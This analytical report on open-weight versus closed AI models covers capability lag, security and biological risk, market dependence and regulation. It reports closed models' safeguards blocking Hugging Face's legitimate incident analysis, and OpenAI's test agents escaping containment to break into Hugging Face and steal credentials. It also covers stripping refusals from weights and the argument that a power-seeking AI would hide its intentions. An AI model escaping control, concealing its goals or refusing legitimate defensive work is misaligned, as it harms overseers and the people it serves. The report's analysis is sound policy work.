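| Published | Source | Ability | Best open-weight model tested | Lag |
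|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Emberson | General | Average of leading models | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | General | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
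| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The figures differ partly because they come from different tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on UK AISI's short cyber tasks, but on the network attack it did worse than a model released seven months earlier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI put it about eight months behind overall. An estimate of how many months open models are behind is therefore of little use without the task it was measured on.

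The lag also depends on whether it is measured from when models are finished or when they are released. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic usually wait months. If so, the lag between the laboratories' abilities is longer than the lag between their releases. Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found almost twice as large a gap on private tests as on public ones, though it says part of this could come from testers running open models on hosts that degrade their performance.

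The gap looked small on another test in November 2026, in which the evaluation company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model reached 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model about 81%. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the difference was larger in the harder of the two networks, where DeepSeek's model reached 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's reached 27.

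### What Project Glasswing gained from the delay

A lag of some months gives defenders time to use the best closed models before criminals can download something similar. UK AISI calls this preparation time. Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt to use it. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from sale and gave it to selected organisations for defence. Anthropic said at the time that such abilities would soon spread.

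Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months later, and in Anthropic's own test it was almost as good as Mythos Preview at building attacks on Chrome. By that measure, Glasswing's members had a head start from early April to late August. Lee and Barry's broader index suggests that they had longer. It puts open models six to seven months behind closed ones, so an open model released in late August would match closed models from January or February, which were weaker than Mythos Preview.

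The members found many more flaws in that time. Thirteen large American companies in the project, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, disclosed about 36 more flaws per company per month than expected, an increase of about 120% on a base of 29, according to a summary of a paper reproduced by Mediafax. The number of flaws found by their own security teams rose from about four a month to 32.

That estimate comes from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not join. Comparing the 13 members with 26 large companies from outside China gives a smaller increase, about 40%. Anthropic also chose the members, and they may have been about to improve anyway. Some of the effect spread beyond them, because independent researchers who had worked on the members' software moved to other companies' products.

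After a flaw is disclosed, someone still has to write a fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. Mythos Preview helped mainly with finding flaws, so these later steps could become the bottleneck. Hacktron's *php2shell* notes that some systems stay vulnerable for months or years after a fix exists, because their operators depend on old software, can't tolerate downtime or have too few staff.

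In the worked example, a short lag changes the decision only slightly. Suppose a competitor publishes an equally capable model after four months, after which the damage and benefits of openness occur whatever the first developer does. If the first developer's model is safe, publishing its weights at once gains 2 a month over cloud access, or 8 in total. If it is dangerous, open release comes to 40 − 1,200 = −1,160 over the four months and cloud access to −292, a difference of 868. Open release is therefore better if the chance of danger is below 8 / 876, or about 0.9%, compared with 0.75% before. The threshold changes little because the competitor's model shortens the time in which the first developer's release can do either extra harm or extra good.

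### Where defences take years

Preparation time is most useful to organisations that can act within it. A browser maker can fix a flaw and update most users' browsers within weeks, but many other systems change far more slowly. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* quotes a warning about security cameras, door controls and heating systems, whose owners often don't know exactly what they have installed and seldom update it. If a hospital replaces such equipment evenly over ten years, it replaces about 3% in four months and 6% in seven.

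Criminals can adapt much faster than their targets. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, points out that a ransomware group, which locks victims' files and demands payment, can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. A new virus is even harder to prepare for, because someone has to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

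Some observers, including Uren (2026) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, doubt that restricting models is worthwhile when open-weight models catch up so quickly. When Uren wrote in June, the best open-weight model matched a closed model from February. Mythos Preview was well ahead of both, so open-weight models were still at least two months from catching up with it.

In the autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, went further and argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without causing obvious havoc. Critical flaws then emerged in widely used software, in a wave people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his claim but says he is nervous about it, and now thinks "fine"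 understates the expensive work ahead.

The October flaws leave the question open. According to Hacktron, researchers with access to closed models made almost all the recent major finds, and the one who found the most serious flaw, in the web language PHP, worked with PHP's maintainers on a fix before the flaw became public, as preparation time is meant to allow. Lambert also compares April with late August, when defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for months. The delay he considers unnecessary may therefore be part of the reason GLM-5.3's first month was quiet.

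Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* discusses when a society can safely wait for a first, smaller disaster before restricting open models. According to the essay, closed models are about six months ahead, which gives time to warn people and prepare. The essay argues that waiting is acceptable for hacking, because governments would probably act after the first billions in damage, long before the internet collapsed. It argues against waiting when an AI might try to take control, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready, and research on how to prevent this could take years.

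Biological attacks are the hard case. According to the essay, models will probably make attackers twice as effective before they make them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would come first and alarm governments. The essay acknowledges, however, that such attacks are very rare and AI progress is fast, so there might be no attempt between those two stages. The first warning would then be a large attack, and the weights that made it possible would already be on private computers.

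## Outside scrutiny, defence and dependence on a few providers

Developers can't take back weights once they publish them, but this is a reason not to publish them only if keeping them on a company's servers is safer. Many supporters of open-weight models doubt that it is. They argue that outsiders can find dangers the developer missed, that defenders need the same tools as attackers, and that society shouldn't rely on a few companies for a technology it needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts part of this. Publishing some models might enable serious misuse, but keeping others closed might hinder science or concentrate a great deal of power.

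### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, some US officials reportedly considered barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies objected in a letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the letter had 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory to decline to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website.

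| The signatories' claim | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| Open weights give more people access to AI at lower cost | Agrees |
| They strengthen competition | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| They give customers more control | Agrees |
| Prohibition is the wrong response to their risks | Agrees; a ban would bind legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to be the attackers |
| Distillation is a normal technique, and targeted laws can deal with abuse | Agrees on targeted laws, but wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation |
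| Outside examination leads to better safeguards | Not necessarily; the opposite is at least as likely |
| Wide access strengthens defence | Not necessarily, and he is especially worried about biology |
| Relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure | No direct answer |
| Governments should avoid premature restrictions | Wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |

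The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested. They mainly dispute whether openness itself makes AI safer and whether governments should require tests before release.

The same test would affect the two kinds of developer differently. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters on the server or admit only vetted customers. A developer of open weights can't rely on either measure, so it might have to withhold the model. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. In August the White House left open-weight models out of its voluntary testing programme, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

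Both sides have money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and that many of the letter's supporters want to weaken Anthropic and OpenAI in the market. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs a model. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Amodei's other two proposals, tighter controls on chip sales to China and the crackdown on distillation, would hold back the company's Chinese competitors.

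Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) explains that David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, calls such proposals regulatory capture because safety rules could protect the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models. OpenAI's position is the hardest to interpret. It signed the letter, but The Decoder cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever advocated a ban on open-weight models.

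Neither the letter nor the reply contains a measurement of whether openness makes AI safer. The signatories rely mainly on the history of open-source software, and Amodei on an argument about viruses and vaccines.

### What outsiders can study without the weights

Much safety research doesn't need the weights, because anyone with an API account can count how often a model gives a wrong or dangerous answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this level of access black-box. With white-box access, testers can also inspect the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it. Some questions require material that neither provides.

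| Question | What researchers need |
|---|---|
| How often does the model give a wrong or harmful answer? | An API |
| How easily can users get past its safeguards? | An API, ideally with the filters on and then off |
| How likely is a dangerous answer that it rarely gives? | An API that also returns the probability of each token |
| Which internal calculations precede a deceptive answer? | The weights, or a tool on the developer's server that shows the calculations |
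| What can the model do once someone has trained away its refusals? | The weights, or permission to fine-tune without restrictions |
| Can another team repeat the test next year? | The weights, or a promise to keep the same version available |
| Did the model see the test questions during training? | The training data |
| Can someone else build the same model? | The training data and code |
| How do people use and misuse it in practice? | Records of conversations |

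Rare answers are hard to observe in testing. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of giving none in a test of 1,000. A tester who can see the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs may be able to estimate how often the dangerous answer would occur without waiting for it to appear.

Anthropic altered GLM-5.3's weights to remove its refusals and found that the model kept most of its abilities. Anthropic could run this test because the weights are open, and Z.ai couldn't prevent a competitor from running it or publishing the result. Z.ai could not have run the same test on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights.

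Research on open models can also protect people who only use closed ones. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers of closed models often adopt safety methods that others worked out on open models.

The last row of the table shows a gap in the case for openness. If a clinic runs a model on its own machine, outsiders with the weights can study how the model might respond to patients, but only the clinic knows its actual responses. A cloud provider has records of responses to millions of users, though it seldom shares them.

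### Access for vetted researchers

A developer can also let selected outsiders examine a closed model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the developer decides whether to grant this access and often limits it to an API. The exceptions include two government bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, which have tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test for dangerous abilities, have also had deeper access in pilot projects.

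| | API customers | Vetted testers | Anyone who downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls access | The developer | The developer, usually under an agreement | Nobody, once the files are public |
| When testing starts | After release | Often before release | Usually after release |
| What they can examine | Answers | Answers; sometimes internal calculations or a version without refusals | All internal calculations, and the effect of any fine-tuning |
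| How long they have | Until the developer changes the model | Often only days | As long as they like |
| Can they stop a dangerous release? | No, but they may prompt a withdrawal | They may persuade the developer to delay it | No |

Vetted testers can find a danger while the developer can still hold the model back. But Charnock and colleagues think some evaluations need more than 20 working days, and they note that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers who want to be invited back may also hesitate to criticise the developer harshly.

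Charnock and colleagues propose giving testers the deepest access to models that are far more capable than their predecessors. They acknowledge that testers could leak secrets or misuse a version that does not refuse requests. Software that lets testers run their own analyses without copying the weights could reduce this risk, but it is still too slow for very large calculations.

An open-weight developer can have outsiders test a model both before and after release. Z.ai, for example, gave security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing it. Even after publication, researchers may not be free to test a model. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers, and that some use licence terms or technical obstacles to hinder tests of their safeguards.

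### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

Anyone may read and change the code of open-source software. The signatories point out that such software now supports most of the internet and many American military systems. They argue that openness has made software more secure than secrecy would have, and they expect it to do the same for AI.

Suppose a program that calculates painkiller doses fails to check whether the patient takes a blood thinner. A programmer who reads the code can find where the check is missing and add it. Others can read her correction and see that it works. Installing the new version then removes that flaw from a clinic's system.

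Suppose a language model recommends too high a dose to people on blood thinners, but only when they call their medicine by its brand name. Nobody can find a faulty line in the weights and correct it, because the model's knowledge of drugs is spread over a huge number of weights that also serve other purposes. Someone could fine-tune the model on correct answers, but even if it then answered 500 test questions correctly, the error might return with a phrase that nobody had tested. The training might also have made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

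More testers would be more likely to find the original error, but finding it wouldn't give them a reliable way to remove it. For much of what models do wrong, researchers know of no repair comparable to correcting a line of code. When they try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, for example, it often comes back after a little fine-tuning.

Another weakness of the comparison with open-source software is that weights released without the training data and code are closer to a finished product that people may run and alter than to the plans for building it. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) instead likens open weights to a blueprint and closed models to a finished product.

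The analogy works better for the ordinary software around a model, such as its filters and the program that runs it. Programmers can fix these in the usual way, although users still have to install the fixes.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a model to plan and carry out many steps) broke into Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the software that processed uploaded data. They then stole passwords and access keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

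Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sort through its security records. It then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions to find out what the agents had done. It first tried leading closed models through their APIs. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

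The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The company says the analysis took hours with AI instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the stolen passwords in the log didn't have to leave the company's systems.

The agents had come from OpenAI, a developer of mostly closed models. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could exploit security flaws. It had tried to keep them off the open internet, but they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a program called Artifactory. Forlini dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible. Reuters reported that OpenAI had not realised this until after Hugging Face's disclosure.

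Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, describes limited damage to customers. The agents reached five customer datasets, which were apparently connected with the test, and some search records.

The incident shows that a closed model's safeguards can hinder a legitimate defender in an emergency and that an open-weight model can do the work instead, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes a similar experience on its author's own team. Sacks claims that Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Both accounts are anecdotes, and Sacks was campaigning against restrictions on open models when he gave his.

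Hugging Face was also an unusual victim, because its business is distributing open models and it has the staff and machines to run a large one. A reader commenting on its disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be any use to a company without such hardware.

Open weights weren't the only possible solution, since a provider could verify security teams in advance, as Anthropic proposes to do for biologists. Hugging Face writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but it advises other companies to test a capable model on their own machines before they need it.

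OpenAI's part in the attack undermines the idea that a model is contained as long as its weights stay on the developer's servers. The incident doesn't show that closed models are more dangerous than open ones, since an open-weight developer could lose control of a model in the same kind of test. Because OpenAI had kept the weights private, it was able to deactivate and encrypt the prototype afterwards, which nobody could have done to every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

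OpenAI (2026) also brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the agents behaved. If a criminal group had run the agents from a private copy, Hugging Face might never have learned who attacked it.

### Whether wide access favours defenders in cybersecurity

Attackers and defenders both look for flaws in software, so a model that is good at finding flaws helps both. Which side benefits more depends on how many flaws defenders fix and whether people install the fixes.

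Suppose a program has 50 flaws. Without a new open-weight model, attackers find two and defenders fix ten. With it, attackers find six and defenders fix 45. If every flaw is equally easy to find, attackers can expect to use this many:

| | On a system with all the fixes | On a system that nobody updates |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 2 × 40/50 = 1.6 | 2 |
| With the model | 6 × 5/50 = 0.6 | 6 |

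The model makes the updated system safer and the neglected one more dangerous. The numbers are invented. In reality, attackers and defenders will tend to find the same easy flaws, which favours whoever looks first and makes early access more valuable to defenders.

The companies in Project Glasswing found many more flaws using Claude Mythos Preview than they had before. This is evidence for giving defenders a strong model, but not for giving one to everybody, because Anthropic chose who could use it.

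Wide access matters more to defenders outside such a programme, like volunteers who maintain open-source software. Pierre Stock of Mistral, a French company that develops open-weight models, told CNN that firms can also use these models to build cyber defences suited to their own needs. He has an interest in promoting them, but his point is plausible because a firm with the weights can fine-tune the model on data from its own systems and past incidents.

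Attackers can benefit too, since even a small open-weight model can cheaply combine known flaws into a working attack. Such attacks mainly threaten organisations that haven't installed the fixes. Wide access probably helps companies that can update within days and harms those that take years. The overall effect depends on how many companies are in each group and how much damage an attack on them would do.

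### Whether wide access favours defenders in biology

Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He argues that defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. A model might design a vaccine faster, but testing, manufacture and delivery would still take time.

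Amodei's argument is about future models, and he presents no test of it. Attackers also have to do laboratory work, and language models gave the novices in the laboratory trial no clear advantage in the main tasks. If practical work is also the main obstacle for trained biologists using current models, a better model will speed up an attack less than he fears.

Computer security also has more defenders who need access than biology does. Almost every organisation has software to protect, and no provider could easily vet them all. Far fewer institutions develop vaccines or track outbreaks, and a provider could check most of them individually. Publishing the weights of a model that is dangerous in biology would therefore add less to defence than publishing those of a model that is good at computer security, while potential attackers would gain access in both cases.

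Vetting would still exclude some legitimate scientists, such as those in countries that a provider doesn't serve. An open-weight model may be the only capable one available to them. A developer could help most of them by publishing a model trained without the most dangerous knowledge.

Amodei wants models tested before release to determine whether wide access favours attackers. Such tests can measure how much a model helps someone plan an attack or design a vaccine, but not how quickly a country would manufacture and distribute the vaccine. Tests alone therefore won't establish whether attackers or defenders gain more.

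### Suspended access and private data

Amodei did not respond to the signatories' warning about single points of failure, which are parts of a system whose failure stops everything that depends on them. His own company, Anthropic, had provided an example six weeks earlier, when US government restrictions led it to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The relaxation of the restrictions was announced on 30 June (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic then restored access to Fable 5 worldwide.

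A provider may also have commercial reasons for turning a customer away. OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from Cursor, a programming tool, in November 2026. Elon Musk's SpaceX had bought Cursor's maker, and OpenAI said it couldn't be sure that SpaceX would keep to the contract, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026).

A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it in such a dispute. It can also choose among competing hosts, which limits what any of them can charge. On the day Kimi K3 was released, though, most hosts selling access to it charged the same as Moonshot. Cheap Chinese models already put pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices, according to The Decoder.

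Open weights prevent a provider from cutting off every user at once, but a flaw in the model can still affect every copy. If 100 hospitals use the same closed cloud model and the provider suspends it, all 100 lose access together. If each hospital runs its own copy of an open-weight model, no provider can stop them all, but a trick that makes one copy reveal patients' records may work on the other 99, and each hospital has to install the correction itself. Concordia AI and Z.ai warn of such failures when many applications are built on a few open models. Using several different models would reduce both risks, but each one would have to be tested and maintained.

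Running a model locally also keeps private data away from the provider. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for analysing sensitive data and for regulated work. If a cloud provider never receives a clinic's medical questions, it can't store them or hand them to a government. But the clinic has to protect the data itself, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows that even a technology company can fail to keep intruders off its servers. A clinic that rents an open-weight model from a host gives up much of this privacy.

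### Dependence on foreign models and chips

Outside the United States, many people took the suspension in June as a warning that Washington could cut them off. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) calls it a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. *Europe can and must break free from AI dependencies*, published by heise, describes the effect on cybersecurity organisations' daily work as minor, but recommends combining cloud services with open models that organisations run themselves. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that European businesses are resisting pressure to buy local products because they expect isolation to make them less efficient.

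Few countries could replace the American models with their own. Respublica cites a Stanford count of notable AI models from 2025, in which the United States produced 59, China 35 and Europe a handful. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so a European hospital that gives up a closed American model may come to depend on a Chinese developer instead. That developer can't switch off the hospital's copy, but it can stop publishing new versions, and the hospital can't find out everything the model was trained to do by inspecting its weights.

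Anyone who runs a model also needs chips, and Nvidia sells more than half of those that AI data centres use. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) cites a British regulator's count of more than 90 partnerships and investments connecting Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. All of these companies except Apple signed the July letter, which warned against letting a few providers control critical technology.

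In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts over three million models, for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that users wouldn't need Nvidia chips to build on the site or deploy models through it. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. If the deal closes as planned in the first half of 2027, the largest seller of AI chips will also own the main website for downloading open-weight models.

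## What laws and standards ask before and after release

Laws on AI models impose duties on developers during training, at release, and for as long as people use the model. A developer that publishes weights can meet most of the duties that apply during training and at release, because it tests the model, documents it and protects the unfinished weights on its own machines. After publication, it can still report what it learns, but it cannot control private copies. A law's effect on open-weight models therefore depends heavily on how much it requires after release.

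### The EU AI Act's exemption

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act uses the term "providers" for companies that develop these models and put them on the market. Since August 2025, providers have had four basic duties. They must write technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

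Article 53 exempts providers of open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights with information about the model's design and use, and the licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that require some users to obtain a separate commercial agreement. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large businesses that sell access to models to obtain such an agreement, so K3 would probably not qualify, even though anyone can download it.

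A model also loses the exemption if it poses systemic risk, meaning that its abilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common rule of thumb is

training calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a provider can argue that its model is safe despite being above it.

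Providers of systemic-risk models must notify the European Commission. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists their other main duties as evaluating the model, running adversarial tests, reporting serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Özcan and colleagues note that it recognises that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. The code encourages their developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

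A developer of open weights can notify regulators about its model, evaluate it and test it against attacks as thoroughly as any other developer. It can protect the weights from theft only until it publishes them. After that, it can report only the incidents that others tell it about, and it can't reduce the risk from existing copies. The Act allows open release of a systemic-risk model, but the developer therefore has to do nearly all its risk reduction beforehand.

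### Responsibility for modified models

Someone who modifies a model can become its provider under EU rules. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, this happens when the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines suggest asking whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

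A clinic that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its discharge letters would fall far below the one-third threshold, so it would avoid duties meant for large developers. But most people who deliberately weaken a model's safety would also fall below it. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, the text researchers used to try to restore the missing knowledge was about 0.06% of the original training text. Even ten passes through it would amount to only about 0.6%, and removing a model's refusals can take even less.

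The one-third figure is only an indication, so a regulator could argue that removing safeguards significantly changes the systemic risk and makes whoever removed them a provider. The regulator would first have to identify that person, who may have uploaded the altered weights under a false name.

Concordia AI and Z.ai say it is unsettled who is responsible for harmful modifications. They argue that companies that adapt models, host them or build products on them each need their own safety procedures, because the original developer's procedures don't transfer with the weights. For example, a host could check who is buying access. Contracts and liability law separately determine who has to pay when an error harms someone.

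### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU threshold. By the same rule of thumb, K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold. A model can therefore count as a systemic risk in Europe but fall outside California's law.

The law has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which covers offering its weights for download. Before or at release, the developer must publish a report on the model and its intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights. After release, developers must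 report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

An open-weight developer can meet all of these duties, although it will hear of fewer incidents than a cloud provider. SB 53 does not require the developer to recall a model or to know who uses it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened. This shorter deadline starts only once the developer knows of the incident, so it doesn't oblige anyone to monitor private copies. Illinois also has a measure on frontier developers, SB 315.

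These state rules may matter for some time. According to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, Congress is much less likely to override state AI laws after the November 2026 elections, and the laws of California, New York, Illinois, Colorado and Texas will probably continue to set the minimum that companies have to meet.

### US federal policy since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor the risks of open-weight models but not to restrict them at that time. It found too little evidence to say either that restrictions were necessary or that they never would be. Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, an opinion article by staff of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, cites the NTIA as concluding that the marginal risks don't justify restrictions,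 which is a stronger claim than the agency made. The NTIA wrote its advice before DeepSeek released R1, and two years before GLM-5.3.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models but left developers to choose between open and closed release. It also proposed making it easier for researchers and start-ups to get computing power. The plan placed no safety duties on open releases.

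In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies would submit their most advanced models for government review. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the government would have access for up to 30 days before release. The White House announced on 3 August that the testing framework was final, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use, or when testing would begin.

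Officials described the framework to companies the next day. The Straits Times, citing unnamed people, reported that the framework would not cover Chinese open-weight models. Xinhua, citing American reports that also relied on unnamed people, said the framework also excluded American open-weight models and applied only to closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. The accounts are compatible, but outsiders could not check either against the text. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that open-source developers had largely been absent from the preview.

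CAISI can still test Chinese models once their weights are public, but a bad result comes too late to prevent the release. The exemption therefore covers the models for which early testing would matter most. Xinhua adds that officials might include open-weight models later if their abilities increased sharply.

The accord that Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed in September didn't close this gap. It is also voluntary and relies mainly on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

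### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

The US government has considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes proposals to issue security warnings, limit government purchases and add developers to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to do certain business with. The Commerce Department had examined adding developers to the list in 2025. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), by mid-October 2026 the department had not listed any Chinese developer over its open-weight models.

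Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports a later idea to require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, but told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American hosts, which keep the data separate. A disclosure rule could embarrass such a company even if it sends no data to China. It would not affect criminals, who would not comply with it. It was unclear at the time of the report whether the idea had much support in the administration.

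The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would instead promote American open models. It was introduced on 27 August 2026 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152*, 2026). A House subcommittee passed it on 1 September (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026), which sent it to the full committee, the latest stage on record. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

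The bill would direct the Commerce Department to find out what prevents people from using American open models and to publish assessments of leading models from "foreign adversaries". These assessments would cover data security, censorship, safeguards against misuse, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The department would also compare the foreign models with American ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. The bill would place no duties on developers before or after release.

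*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses the bill of double standards. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but the complaint is partly justified. Anyone can also remove the safeguards from an American open-weight model, so an assessment of misuse that covers only foreign models would miss part of the risk.

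Other proposals would impose binding duties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes support in both parties for requiring leading developers to have risk frameworks. The National Law Review adds that Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the committee responsible, wants independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports.

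Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but they will need some Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass. Industry groups are already lobbying. On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported an appeal by the Business Software Alliance in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

### China's combination of openness and control

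In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source but also for security and control (Webster, 2026). China's 2023 rules on generative AI similarly give development and security equal weight. Some observers took Xi's support for open source as approval for publishing ever more capable weights, but Webster concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not decided how to balance development and security.

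Those rules apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues find that they focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and deal less with dangerous abilities that testing might reveal. They cover services offered to the public in China, but not research that stays inside a laboratory. A company that runs an open-weight model as a public chatbot in China has continuing duties, but most of the rules can't practically be enforced against someone who downloads the same weights in another country.

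A Chinese standards body, TC260, has advised developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify forbidden uses and tell users what security duties they take on when they download a model. A developer can do all this before release but can't make users comply.

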